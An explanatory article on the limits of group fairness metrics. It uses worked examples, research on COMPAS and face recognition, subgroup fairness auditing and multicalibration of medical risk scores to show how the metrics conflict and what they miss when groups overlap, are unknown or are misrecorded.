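# Limits of group fairness metrics when groups overlap, are unknown, change or are misrecorded

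## What group fairness metrics measure and what they assume

Group fairness metrics are statistics for checking whether a classifier treats some groups of people worse than others. A classifier here is any procedure that sorts people into two categories, such as approved and refused. To apply a metric, an auditor chooses a rate, such as the share of applicants who get a loan, calculates it for each group, and compares the results. The characteristic that divides the groups, such as race or sex, is called the protected attribute. Auditors have made such comparisons for court risk scores, hiring tests and welfare fraud software.

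### A worked example

Suppose an insurer receives claims from 1,000 people, 400 in group A and 600 in group B. Software flags the claims most likely to contain errors, and an investigator checks each flagged claim. Also suppose the insurer later checks the unflagged claims, so it knows which of the 1,000 contained errors. It can then record the software's right and wrong decisions for each group in a table called a confusion matrix.

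| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claim, flagged (true positive, TP) | 150 | 90 |
| Wrong claim, not flagged (false negative, FN) | 50 | 30 |
| Sound claim, flagged (false positive, FP) | 100 | 60 |
| Sound claim, not flagged (true negative, TN) | 100 | 420 |
| Total | 400 | 600 |

All the usual rates come from these eight counts. They differ mainly in what goes under the fraction line.

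| Rate | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share whose claims are wrong | (TP + FN) / total | 50% | 20% |
| Selection rate: share flagged | (TP + FP) / total | 62.5% | 25% |
| True positive rate (TPR): share of wrong claims flagged | TP / (TP + FN) | 75% | 75% |
| False positive rate (FPR): share of sound claims flagged | FP / (FP + TN) | 50% | 12.5% |
| Precision: share of flagged claims that are wrong | TP / (TP + FP) | 60% | 60% |

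The insurer can correctly say that a flag is right equally often in both groups and that the software catches the same share of wrong claims in each. But a claimant in group A can also correctly say that people with sound claims are four times as likely to face an investigator in A as in B. Another measure divides the false positives by the size of the whole group, which gives 25% for A and 10% for B. Amsterdam chose this measure for a welfare fraud model, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

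### Four definitions

Statistical parity holds when every group has the same selection rate. The insurer's software is far from meeting this standard, but software that made no mistakes would also fail, because it would flag exactly the 50% of group A and the 20% of group B whose claims are wrong. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, criticize statistical parity for this. They also object that a firm could choose well among its male applicants and badly among its female applicants and still satisfy the definition, as long as it selected the same percentage of each. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, thinks the definition suits hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but finds it hard to justify for predicting who will reoffend.

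Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues proposed instead, requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups, so that decisions vary with a person's group only as far as true outcomes do. A perfect classifier always meets this requirement. The insurer's software does not, because its true positive rates are equal but its false positive rates differ. A finished model that fails can be adjusted by setting a different score cutoff for each group and, where that is not enough, deciding some cases by a weighted coin toss. The drawback is that whoever runs the model must know each person's group at the moment of decision.

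Equal opportunity is a weaker requirement that only true positive rates be equal across groups. Hardt and colleagues had in mind cases where the positive outcome is welcome, such as repaying a loan. In that case, people who would repay have the same chance of getting the loan whatever their group. Equal opportunity is much less reassuring in the insurer's case, because it requires only that the insurer catch wrong claims equally often in each group and doesn't cover people whose claims are sound. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, use the same name for equal false positive rates, which are arguably more relevant when a flag is a burden. Readers therefore need to see the formula to interpret a report that a system "satisfies equal opportunity".

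Calibration applies to scores rather than to yes-or-no decisions. A score is calibrated if, among people given a predicted risk of v, a share v turn out to have the outcome. For example, 30% of those scored 0.3 and 80% of those scored 0.8 would have it. As a fairness requirement, calibration must hold within each group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) give a practical reason for this in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. If a score of 0.3 meant a 20% risk for one group and a 40% risk for another, anyone using the score would have an incentive to treat people with the same score differently according to their group.

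Calibration is closely related to equal precision, but a calibrated score can still give unequal precision once somebody sets a cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.5 and the flagged people all score 0.9 in one group and 0.6 in the other, precision is 90% in the first group and 60% in the second, even though the scores are calibrated in both groups.

### Why the definitions conflict

The gap in the insurer's false positive rates follows from the other numbers in the table. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The outcome is true for pN of them, and the classifier catches a share TPR of these, so TP = TPR · p · N. The other (1 − p)N people supply the false positives, so FP = FPR · (1 − p) · N. Precision is TP / (TP + FP), and a little rearranging turns that into FP / TP = (1 − precision) / precision. Substituting the first two expressions into this last one and solving for FPR gives

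FPR = [p / (1 − p)] · [(1 − precision) / precision] · TPR

Chouldechova used this identity to show that the definitions conflict. If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate, the last two factors are the same for both groups, so their false positive rates are proportional to p / (1 − p), the odds of the outcome in each group. The false positive rate is 1 × 2/3 × 0.75 = 0.5 for group A and 1/4 × 2/3 × 0.75 = 0.125 for group B.

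Equalizing the error rates creates a gap in precision instead. Suppose the insurer retunes the software to satisfy equalized odds, so that both groups have a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 25%. Group A then has 150 true and 50 false positives, a precision of 75%. Group B has 90 true and 120 false positives, a precision of 43%, so most of the people flagged in group B have done nothing wrong.

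When base rates differ, yes-or-no decisions can avoid the conflict between fairness metrics in two cases. In the first, which is rare, the classifier never flags anyone wrongly, so its false positive rate is zero in every group. In the second, the classifier never flags anyone correctly, so its precision is zero in every group and it is useless.

For calibrated scores the exceptions are narrower still. Kleinberg and colleagues ask for three things at once: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who have the outcome, and the same average score in both groups for people who do not. Call the first average y and the second x. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who have the outcome. Dividing by the size of the group gives

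(1 − p)x + py = p, or equivalently x = [p / (1 − p)] · (1 − y)

In each group, x would have to equal the group's odds times 1 − y. With the insurer's base rates, that is 1 − y in group A and a quarter of 1 − y in group B. Both can be true only if y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction. So the three conditions can hold together only when prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only when the data are close to one of those two cases. The proof does not depend on how the scores were produced, so it applies to a panel of human judges as well as to a computer.

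These papers responded to a dispute over COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both races. Chouldechova examined the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both sides were correct. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white defendants, so the odds of reoffending were about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. If precision and the true positive rate had been equal for both groups, the false positive rate would also have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also gave a high-risk rating to a larger share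 of Black reoffenders than of white ones, which raised the ratio further.

The gap in false positive rates can still do harm. Chouldechova also calculates its effect under a simple policy that gives people rated high risk a fixed heavier penalty and everyone else a lighter one. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups is the difference in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. In the insurer's case, if an investigation delays payment by 30 days, claimants with sound claims wait an average of 15 days longer in group A and just under 4 days longer in group B. Whether that matters more than having a flag mean the same thing in both groups is a moral question that algebra cannot settle. Kleinberg and colleagues expressly decline to recommend one definition over another.

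### Why the metrics spread

Group comparisons require little information. Hardt and colleagues call their definition "oblivious", meaning that checking it takes only each person's group, the decision and the true outcome. An auditor doesn't need to inspect the model or know which data went into it, which helps when the model is a trade secret. Kearns and colleagues see a related advantage in that an auditor can check a statistical definition without assuming anything about the underlying population. The auditor also doesn't need a theory of who deserves what. Individual fairness, by contrast, requires that people who are similar for the task be treated similarly, so someone must first define what makes two people similar.

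Hardt and colleagues themselves prove one limit of using only counts of groups, decisions and outcomes. Two situations can produce identical counts even though the group, the other data and the outcome depend on one another differently. Most people might call the decisions fair in one situation and unfair in the other, but no test that uses only the counts can tell the two situations apart.

In *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) attribute the dominance of group fairness partly to its ease of computation and partly to its similarity to European rules on indirect discrimination, which concern neutral-looking practices that put one group at a particular disadvantage. They warn that the metrics and the rules are not equivalent, since an unequal selection rate neither proves discrimination nor rules it out.

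The best-known American counterpart is the four-fifths rule, from 1978 guidelines on employee selection. According to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". If an employer hires 30% of male applicants and 21% of female applicants, the ratio is 0.7, which falls below the threshold. The guidelines still accept a procedure with adverse impact if the employer has properly shown that it is valid for the job. A difference too small to breach the threshold can count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant.

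The guidelines may be rescinded. In June 2026 the Justice Department accused the commission of violating civil rights law by issuing guidelines that in effect pressed employers to consider race, according to CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws*. The commission has since sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The commission's agenda projected that the change would take effect in January 2027, but it would not alter how other agencies apply the guidelines, according to the National Law Review.

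### Five assumptions

The insurer's table looks like a plain record of fact. It is one only if the following hold.

1. The listed groups are the right ones. Somebody decided to compare A with B, and *Relative notions of fairness*, a textbook chapter, treats the choice of groups as a question that needs its own justification. A comparison along one line can miss a gap along another: in an example from Kearns and colleagues, a classifier that selects only Black men and white women selects half of each race and half of each sex.

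2. The auditor knows each person's group. Hardt and colleagues assume this outright. In practice, as Grazioso and colleagues observe, the information may be missing, or someone may have inferred it from other data. Leaving the protected attribute out of the model does not remove the need for it, because other features often reveal it anyway, and without it nobody can fill in the table.

3. The records put people in the correct group. Suppose clerks file a random tenth of each group under the wrong letter. The false positive rates in the insurer's table become about 42% and 14%, and a true gap of 37.5 percentage points shrinks on paper to 28. The software has not changed and neither has anyone's treatment.

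4. The population stays as it was when the auditor measured it. If the base rate in group B rises from 20% to 35% while the software's true and false positive rates there stay the same, precision in B climbs from 60% to 76%. It no longer matches group A's, although nobody has touched the software. Researchers call a difference of this sort between the population tested and the population served a distribution shift.

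5. Averages are what fairness is about. *The Fairness Field Guide* points out that group statistics offer guarantees to the "average" member of a group and none to individuals. Group A's false positive rate of 50% would fit software that in effect tossed a coin over each of the 200 people with sound claims. It would fit equally well if the software flagged all 100 of those who live north of the river and none of the 100 who live south of it.

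## Fair by race and by sex, unfair by both: auditing every subgroup

Suppose an employer's software works like the classifier in the previous section that selects only Black men and white women. If 400 people apply for a job, 100 from each combination of race and sex, the selection rates are:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White applicants | 0% | 100% | 50% |
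| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who compares the races and then the sexes finds perfect statistical parity both times. Kearns and colleagues call the pattern fairness gerrymandering. Equal error rates can hide a gap in the same way. If half of each group is qualified, the software accepts 50% of the unqualified applicants of each race and of each sex, but it accepts all of the unqualified Black men and none of the unqualified Black women. This can happen without anyone intending it, because an algorithm that must equalize rates by race and by sex separately can meet both requirements by shifting the unfairness to combinations of race and sex.

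### Face analysis software

The best-known evidence on combinations of groups comes from software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. The tests took place in April and May 2017, and the error rates below describe the products as they were then.

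| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker skin | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter skin | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Unlike in the job example, the simple comparisons already show gaps here, but they don't show clearly who is most affected by the errors. Face++ had an error rate of 16.5% for darker-skinned people overall, yet it did best on darker-skinned men and got darker-skinned women wrong a third of the time. Darker-skinned women appeared in 21% of the photographs but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors, depending on the product.

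The European photographs tended to be sharper, which might have explained the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked at the South African photographs alone, which were of comparable resolution. There, Microsoft's software misclassified 24% of darker-skinned women but no men or lighter-skinned women. The cause is less clear, which matters to a developer who wants to fix the software but doesn't change who was misclassified. *Gender Shades* suggests that skin colour may be correlated with facial geometry or styles of presentation that were rare in the training data, and *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) cites experiments in which skin type by itself had little effect.

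Identifying a person is a different task from guessing their sex, and the police do a lot of it. British forces and other agencies run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the search software. The full results are in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which the government published in December 2025. The testers searched for 401 volunteers in a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, balanced by sex and ethnicity. In 3,914 of the searches the volunteer was not in the database, so any match above the chosen similarity threshold was a false positive. At a threshold of 0.8, the share of these searches that produced one was:

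| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 3.0% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Black | 9.9% | 0.4% | 5.5% |
| White | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.04% |
| All subjects | 3.8% | 1.5% | 2.7% |

The false positive rate for Black men is below the average for men, and nearly all the false positives for Black subjects come from women. Someone who saw only the last column and the last row would miss this and conclude that the software does badly on Black people and on women. Among Asian subjects, men have the higher rate, though the difference is not statistically significant.

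The testers chose a threshold of 0.8 because differences are visible there. At 0.9 they found no false positives, but the software missed 8% of the people who were in the database. The Home Office says that at the threshold police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches where a photograph exists. In the laboratory's tests, it reached 99% only at thresholds of 0.8 or lower, so the gaps probably occur in police searches too.

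A false positive directly harms somebody in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the search picture. Most false candidates share the sex and ethnicity of the person the police are looking for, so which groups are harmed depends on the mix of searches as well as the software. With equal numbers of searches for each of the six groups and a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false candidates. When the National Physical Laboratory reweighted the searches to match arrest figures, that share fell to 9%, and the share of white men rose from 4% to 29%.

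The Home Office replies that trained staff check every match and that police must seek other evidence before acting. It has also bought replacement software from Idemia, which can run at settings with no significant demographic variation, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests. Cognitec, which made the old software, says that later versions have much less bias than the one the police use, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that forces had wanted to keep the biased system and had complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

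Live face recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist, shows a similar pattern. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used a watchlist of 180,000 faces and video of the volunteers walking past street cameras. At a threshold of 55, which some deployments have used, the differences between groups were not significant. But there were only seven false alerts, involving three people, which is too few to show whether there is a gap. At a looser threshold of 40, the false positive rate was 10.2% for Black women, 3.1% for Black men and below 0.4% for white people of either sex.

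### One limit for every subgroup

Testers can compare six combinations by eye. But 20 yes-or-no attributes define over a million groups, and attributes measured on a scale, such as income, define infinitely many. Kearns and colleagues therefore set a single limit, γ, for a whole collection of subgroups. For selection rates, their definition of subgroup fairness requires that every subgroup in the collection satisfy

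(subgroup's share of the population) × |subgroup's selection rate − overall selection rate| ≤ γ

In the job example, Black men are a quarter of the applicants and their selection rate is 50 percentage points above the overall rate, so the product is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The product is the same for the other three combinations. The auditor compares each group's rate with the overall rate, so she needs no reference group.

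For false positive rates, the gap is between the subgroup's rate and the overall one, and the share counts only people in the subgroup for whom the outcome is not true. In the insurer example from the previous section, group A's 200 sound claims are 20% of all 1,000 claims. Its false positive rate is 50%, against 23.5% overall, so the product is 0.2 × 0.265 = 0.053. Group B's sound claims are 48% of all claims, and its false positive rate is about 11 percentage points below the overall rate, so its product is 0.48 × 0.11, also about 0.053. A group and everyone outside it always get the same result, because an excess of false positives in one, relative to the overall rate, is matched by an equal shortfall in the other.

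Multiplying the product, 0.053, by the 1,000 claimants gives 53, the number of sound claims flagged in group A beyond what the overall rate would produce. So γ limits the number of extra people in any subgroup who suffer a wrong decision, as a share of the whole population, but it does not directly limit the risk to each member.

No useful classifier could meet this requirement for every possible set of people. An auditor could always list the people with sound claims whom the software flagged and call them a subgroup, and their false positive rate would be 100% by construction. Any classifier that makes mistakes is "unfair" to such a group, and the auditor learns nothing from the list about how the classifier treats any recognisable kind of person.

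Kearns and colleagues avoid this by taking subgroups only from a collection of simple rules over the protected attributes. The rules could be conjunctions, such as "Black and female and over 60", or linear thresholds, which put a person in the subgroup if a weighted sum of their attributes passes a cutoff. "Simple" here means that the collection has a low VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of people that the rules can split in every possible way. Such rules can't isolate each individual mistake in a large dataset, so a moderate sample is enough to estimate the product for all the subgroups at once. With d yes-or-no attributes there are 2^d groups, but the sample needs to grow only in proportion to d.

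The restriction also limits what an audit can find. If the insurer's software flags every valid claim north of the river and none south of it, the audit will detect this only if the list of attributes includes location or something correlated with it.

### Finding the worst-treated subgroup

Even with enough data, an auditor may need a long time to find the worst subgroup among millions. Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is essentially the same problem as weak agnostic learning, a standard problem in the theory of machine learning. A weak agnostic learner predicts labels using rules from a fixed collection, without assuming that any rule is perfect. If the best rule beats a coin toss by some margin, the learner must find a rule that also beats a coin toss, though perhaps by a smaller margin.

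The connection is easiest to see for a classifier that accepts exactly half of all applicants.

1. The auditor collects each person's protected attributes and the classifier's decision, and tries to predict the decision from the attributes. The true outcome plays no part.
2. Suppose a subgroup with share α has an acceptance rate of 1/2 + β. The auditor guesses "accepted" for its members and "rejected" for everyone else. The guess is right for 1/2 + β of the members.
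3. Because the overall acceptance rate is 1/2, the rate outside the subgroup must be 1/2 − αβ/(1 − α). The guess "rejected" is therefore right for 1/2 + αβ/(1 − α) of the outsiders.
4. Weighting the two figures by α and 1 − α gives a total accuracy of 1/2 + 2αβ.

So the accuracy exceeds the 1/2 expected from a coin toss by exactly twice the product in the definition of subgroup fairness. In the job example, guessing that the software accepts Black men and rejects everyone else is right for 75% of applicants, which is 1/2 + 2 × 0.125. If a subgroup's acceptance rate is below average, the auditor instead guesses that the software rejects the subgroup and accepts everyone else.

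Conversely, any rule that predicts the decisions better than a coin toss identifies a subgroup with an unusual acceptance rate, and the best predictor identifies the worst violation. If nothing in the protected attributes helps to predict the decisions, no subgroup in the collection has an unusual acceptance rate. To audit false positive rates, the auditor repeats the test using only people whose actual outcome was negative.

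Because of this equivalence, auditing is as hard as agnostic learning, which is hard in the worst case even for conjunctions and linear thresholds. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can audit every possible dataset in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. But real datasets are seldom the worst case, and people routinely predict labels with methods such as logistic regression. The equivalence holds for each dataset separately, so a method that predicts the decisions in a dataset well will also audit that dataset well.

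When an audit of this kind finds a badly treated subgroup, anyone can check the result by counting, but an audit that finds none may have missed one.

### The Learner and the Auditor

The same search can help to build a fairer classifier. Kearns and colleagues set up a game between two algorithms, a Learner that chooses classifiers and an Auditor that chooses subgroups. The score is the classifier's error plus a penalty for unfairness to the chosen subgroup. The Learner tries to make the score small and the Auditor tries to make it large. In the version that Kearns and colleagues ran, each round has two moves:

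- The Learner trains a new classifier against the average of all the Auditor's past choices. If a subgroup has had too many false positives, flagging its members becomes more costly, and if it has had too few, flagging them becomes cheaper. An ordinary learning method then minimizes the total cost.
- The Auditor takes all the Learner's past classifiers together, averages their decisions and looks for the subgroup with the largest violation. If the violation exceeds γ, the Auditor adds a penalty for that subgroup. Otherwise it adds nothing.

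The final system keeps the whole collection of classifiers and picks one at random for each new case, so two people with identical records can get different decisions. The fairness guarantee covers the average over these random choices.

A solution always exists, because a classifier that flags nobody has a false positive rate of zero in every subgroup. The aim is to find a more accurate one. Kearns and colleagues prove that a more elaborate version of the game gets close to the lowest possible error in a polynomial number of steps if both players have perfect learning methods. The version they ran is simpler and faster per round, but is proven to converge only in the limit. Perfect learning methods don't exist for these problems, so both players used linear regression.

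### Predicting crime in 1,994 communities

Kearns and colleagues tried the game on Communities and Crime, a dataset that describes 1,994 American communities with 122 features. The task was to predict which communities were in the top 30% for violent crime. The 18 protected attributes were mostly about race, such as the percentage of residents and of police officers in each racial group. A subgroup was any set of communities that a linear threshold over these attributes could define. A false positive was a lower-crime community that the classifier labeled as high-crime.

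Labelling every community as lower-crime gives an error of 0.30. The game produced a range of classifiers, from one with an error of 0.12 and unfairness of 0.025 to one with an error of 0.21 and no unfairness that the Auditor could find. The first classifier wrongly flags up to about 50 more communities in its worst-treated subgroup than it would at the overall false-positive rate. Removing this excess raises the total number of wrong predictions from about 240 to about 420. In a second paper, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) cut unfairness on the same data from 0.026 to below 0.005, while error rose from 0.12 to 0.16.

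These figures all come from the classifiers' training data. They show that the game can find a compromise within a dataset, but not that the compromise would hold for new communities.

The second paper also checks whether the Auditor missed any unfair subgroups. With only two protected attributes, the percentages of white and of Black residents, it could test 400 subgroups one by one. Before any correction, the product exceeded 0.02 in 61% of them, and communities with many white and few Black residents had the higher false positive rates. The bias had reversed by round 7 and again by round 13. By round 1,301, the product was below 0.0028 in all 400. This is good evidence that the regression method works with two attributes, but a search this thorough isn't possible with 18.

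The second paper tests whether equalizing false positive rates for each attribute separately also equalizes them for combinations of attributes. It uses four datasets, adding bar exam results, student grades and incomes from the census-based Adult dataset. On the bar exam data, fairness on single attributes also brought subgroup fairness, with almost nothing more required. On the other three, classifiers that were fair on single attributes did worse on subgroups than those from the game.

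On the student data, the separate approach reduced unfairness to 0.002 at best and the game reduced it to zero, but the dataset has only 396 students, so that difference amounts to less than one extra false positive. The evidence from the crime and income data is stronger, although on the income data the game was still oscillating after about 180,000 rounds. It still produced usable classifiers along the way, as the second paper points out, but without the neat relation between γ and error that the theory predicts.

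### What the limit permits in small groups

Because the definition multiplies the gap by the group's share of the population, it allows larger gaps in smaller groups. At γ = 0.01, the rate for a subgroup with half the population can differ from the overall rate by at most 2 percentage points. The limit is 10 points for a subgroup with a tenth of the population and 50 points for one with 2%, and there is no limit for one with 1% or less.

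In the British police test, Black women were about 15% of the volunteers, and their false positive rate at the 0.8 threshold was 7.2 points above the overall rate. Multiplying the two gives about 0.011, so the software would narrowly fail at γ = 0.01. But Black people are 4% of the population of England and Wales, and Black women about half of that. If the searches followed the same proportions, the product would be about 0.002 and the software would pass easily, even though the false positive rate for Black women would still be 9.9%.

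Kearns and colleagues defend the weighting on statistical grounds, since nobody can reliably estimate a rate from a handful of people. That is a good reason to leave out very small groups, but a weaker one for allowing a 50-point gap in a group that makes up 2% of a million people, because 20,000 members are plenty for an accurate estimate. An auditor with that much data could set a minimum group size and a maximum gap separately instead of combining them in one number. The current definition suits someone who wants to limit the total number of extra errors. It is much less suitable for protecting small minorities, which is a common reason for looking at combinations of attributes.

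### Later methods

A newer measure, maximum subgroup discrepancy, looks at the same unfairness from the other direction. It compares each subgroup's share of the people a classifier accepts with its share of the people it rejects, and takes the largest difference. In the job example, Black men are 50% of those accepted and 0% of those rejected, so the discrepancy is 0.5. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, prove that for any subgroup

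discrepancy = (share × gap) / (overall acceptance rate × overall rejection rate)

For Black men this gives 0.125 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, as it should. The denominator is the same for every subgroup, so the worst subgroup is always the same under both measures. The newer measure therefore gives less weight to small groups, like the older one.

The two numbers can still be very different when acceptance, or flagging, is rare. Suppose that software flags 1% of people, but 3% of a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the population. The product is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, which looks negligible, but the discrepancy is 0.2, because the subgroup makes up 30% of the people flagged and about 10% of the rest. The formula also limits how large the older measure can be. Since a discrepancy can't be greater than 1, the product can't be greater than 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 when software flags 1% of people. Any such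 software passes an audit of selection rates at γ = 0.01, no matter whom it flags, so an auditor should take the overall rate into account when setting γ.

Němeček and colleagues also change the search method to mixed-integer optimization, in which a solver selects the attributes to include in the rule and can prove that no worse subgroup exists. This removes the doubt about what a regression method might have missed, but solving time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. To train a classifier, they solve for one, find its worst-treated subgroup, add a constraint for that subgroup and solve again. Often fewer than ten constraints are enough. They mostly define subgroups by conjunctions of attributes rather than linear thresholds, because a conjunction names one group that people can recognise, while a threshold can combine parts of several groups.

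Overlapping groups are harder to handle when a language model does the classification. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (Xian, Wan and Zhao, 2025) proposes a method for models whose inner workings the user cannot access. The user prompts the model to estimate how likely each combination of group and outcome is, such as "white, with an income above $50,000", and then trains a small classifier on these estimates with a fairness constraint. The paper reports good trade-offs between accuracy and fairness on five datasets, using GPT-4o and three open models.

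Their definitions put each person in exactly one group from a single list. To cover race and sex together, the user would have to list every combination as a group. With five races, two sexes and two outcomes, a single question needs 20 answer options, and GPT-4o's interface returned only 20 probabilities at the time. Adding four age bands would raise the number of options to 80. Splitting the question into several prompts shortens each list, but the small classifier still needs labelled examples from every combination. Němeček and colleagues consider such lists inadequate in general, because the number of combinations grows exponentially while the data for each one runs out.

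## Heart and fracture risk scores: calibration across many overlapping groups

The methods in the previous section deal with yes-or-no decisions, but doctors often work from an estimated risk. The Pooled Cohort Equations, an American heart score, estimate a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. FRAX estimates the ten-year risk of fractures from weak bones. Doctors commonly offer treatment above a certain risk, so a score that is too high or too low for some group of patients leads to the wrong prescriptions. In one set of Californian health records, the heart score overestimated risk by 68% for white women and by 125% for Black men, according to *Risk-enhancing factors and social determinants of health in risk assessment* (2024). An overestimate of 125% means that a group with an actual risk of 4% gets an average score of 9%.

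Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, checked the heart and fracture risk scores on records from the Israeli health fund Clalit, with 1,021,041 patients for the heart score and 1,116,324 for the fracture score. They defined subgroups by combining age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. Both scores were well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in a substantial share of the subgroups. The researchers then adapted an algorithm that Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, had designed to calibrate predictions across many overlapping groups.

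### What multicalibration requires

A score can be calibrated within a few large groups and still treat people unfairly. Suppose half the members of a group are certain to have the outcome and the other half are certain not to. A score of 0.5 for everyone is calibrated for the group, but it ignores the difference between the two halves even if the data show who belongs to which. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore require calibration within every subgroup in a large collection, and call this multicalibration.

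To state it formally, let p\*ᵢ be person i's true probability of the outcome, given the information available, and let Sᵥ be the members of subgroup S whose predicted risk is v. A score is α-calibrated on S if, after setting aside at most a share α of the members,

|average of p\*ᵢ over Sᵥ − v| ≤ α for every v

Some members are set aside because too few people receive certain predicted values to check them. A score is α-multicalibrated on a collection C if it is α-calibrated on every subgroup in C. The subgroups can overlap and need not involve a protected attribute. We can observe who had the outcome but not p\*, though in a large subgroup the average of p\* is nearly the same as the fraction of members who had the outcome.

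At α = 0.02, women over 65 with a score of 10% must have an average true risk between 8% and 12%. This limit doesn't loosen for smaller subgroups, so it avoids the very wide gaps that Kearns and colleagues' share-weighted limit allows in small minorities. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues set a minimum subgroup size, γ, separately, and groups below it get no protection.

Multiaccuracy is a weaker requirement under which only the average prediction in each subgroup has to be right to within α. If everyone in a subgroup has a risk of 50%, a score that gives half of them 0% and the other half 100% is multiaccurate but not calibrated.

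### Correcting one subgroup at a time

The algorithm can start from any score:

1. Sort the predicted risks into narrow bands.
2. For a subgroup and a band, compare the average predicted risk with the share of people who had the outcome.
3. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, add the difference to each of those people's predictions.
4. Continue until a full pass through all the subgroups and bands finds nothing to correct.

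Suppose a heart score gives all of 4,000 patients a risk of 10%. There are 1,000 patients in each combination of age and sex, and their actual risks are:

| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 65 | 14% | 18% | 16% |
| 65 or under | 2% | 6% | 4% |
| All ages | 8% | 12% | 10% |

The score is perfectly calibrated for the population as a whole. If the collection contains women, people over 65, and everyone, the algorithm might proceed like this:

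| Subgroup and current score | Patients this covers | Actual risk and new score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Women at 10% | All women | 8% |
| 2. Over-65s at 8% | Women over 65 | 14% |
| 3. Over-65s at 10% | Men over 65 | 18% |
| 4. Women at 8% | Women 65 or under | 2% |
| 5. Everyone at 10% | Men 65 or under | 6% |

After the first correction, the predictions for women are right on average. The second correction raises the prediction for older women to 14% and leaves younger women at 8%, so the average for women rises to 11%, which is too high. The fourth correction lowers the prediction for younger women to 2%, which brings the average for women back to the correct 8%.

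The algorithm has also found the right risk for all four combinations of age and sex, but only by luck, because the collection didn't list any of them. If the risk had been 14% for older women and younger men and 6% for everyone else, then women, over-65s and the whole population would each have averaged 10%, and the algorithm would have stopped without correcting anything. This is fairness gerrymandering again, and the remedy is to include the combinations in the collection, as Barda and colleagues did.

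To score new patients, the software needs a record of the corrections it made. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes a simple method of saving the corrections as a list and replaying them in order. A new 70-year-old female patient's score would start at 10%, drop to 8% and then rise to 14%.

### Why the corrections stop

Since one correction can spoil another, the algorithm might seem likely to go round in circles. It can't, because every correction reduces the total squared error. Suppose the algorithm corrects a set T of people whose predictions, xᵢ, are too low by δ on average. The sum of their errors, p\*ᵢ − xᵢ, is then |T|δ, where |T| is the number of people in T. Adding δ to each prediction reduces the total squared error by

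Σ(p\*ᵢ − xᵢ)² − Σ(p\*ᵢ − xᵢ − δ)² = 2δ · |T|δ − |T|δ² = |T|δ²

The result is the same when the predictions are too high and δ is negative. In the example, the first correction reduces the total squared error by 2,000 × 0.02² = 0.8. The other four reduce it by 3.6, 6.4, 3.6 and 1.6. Together they remove 16, which is all of the original score's squared error.

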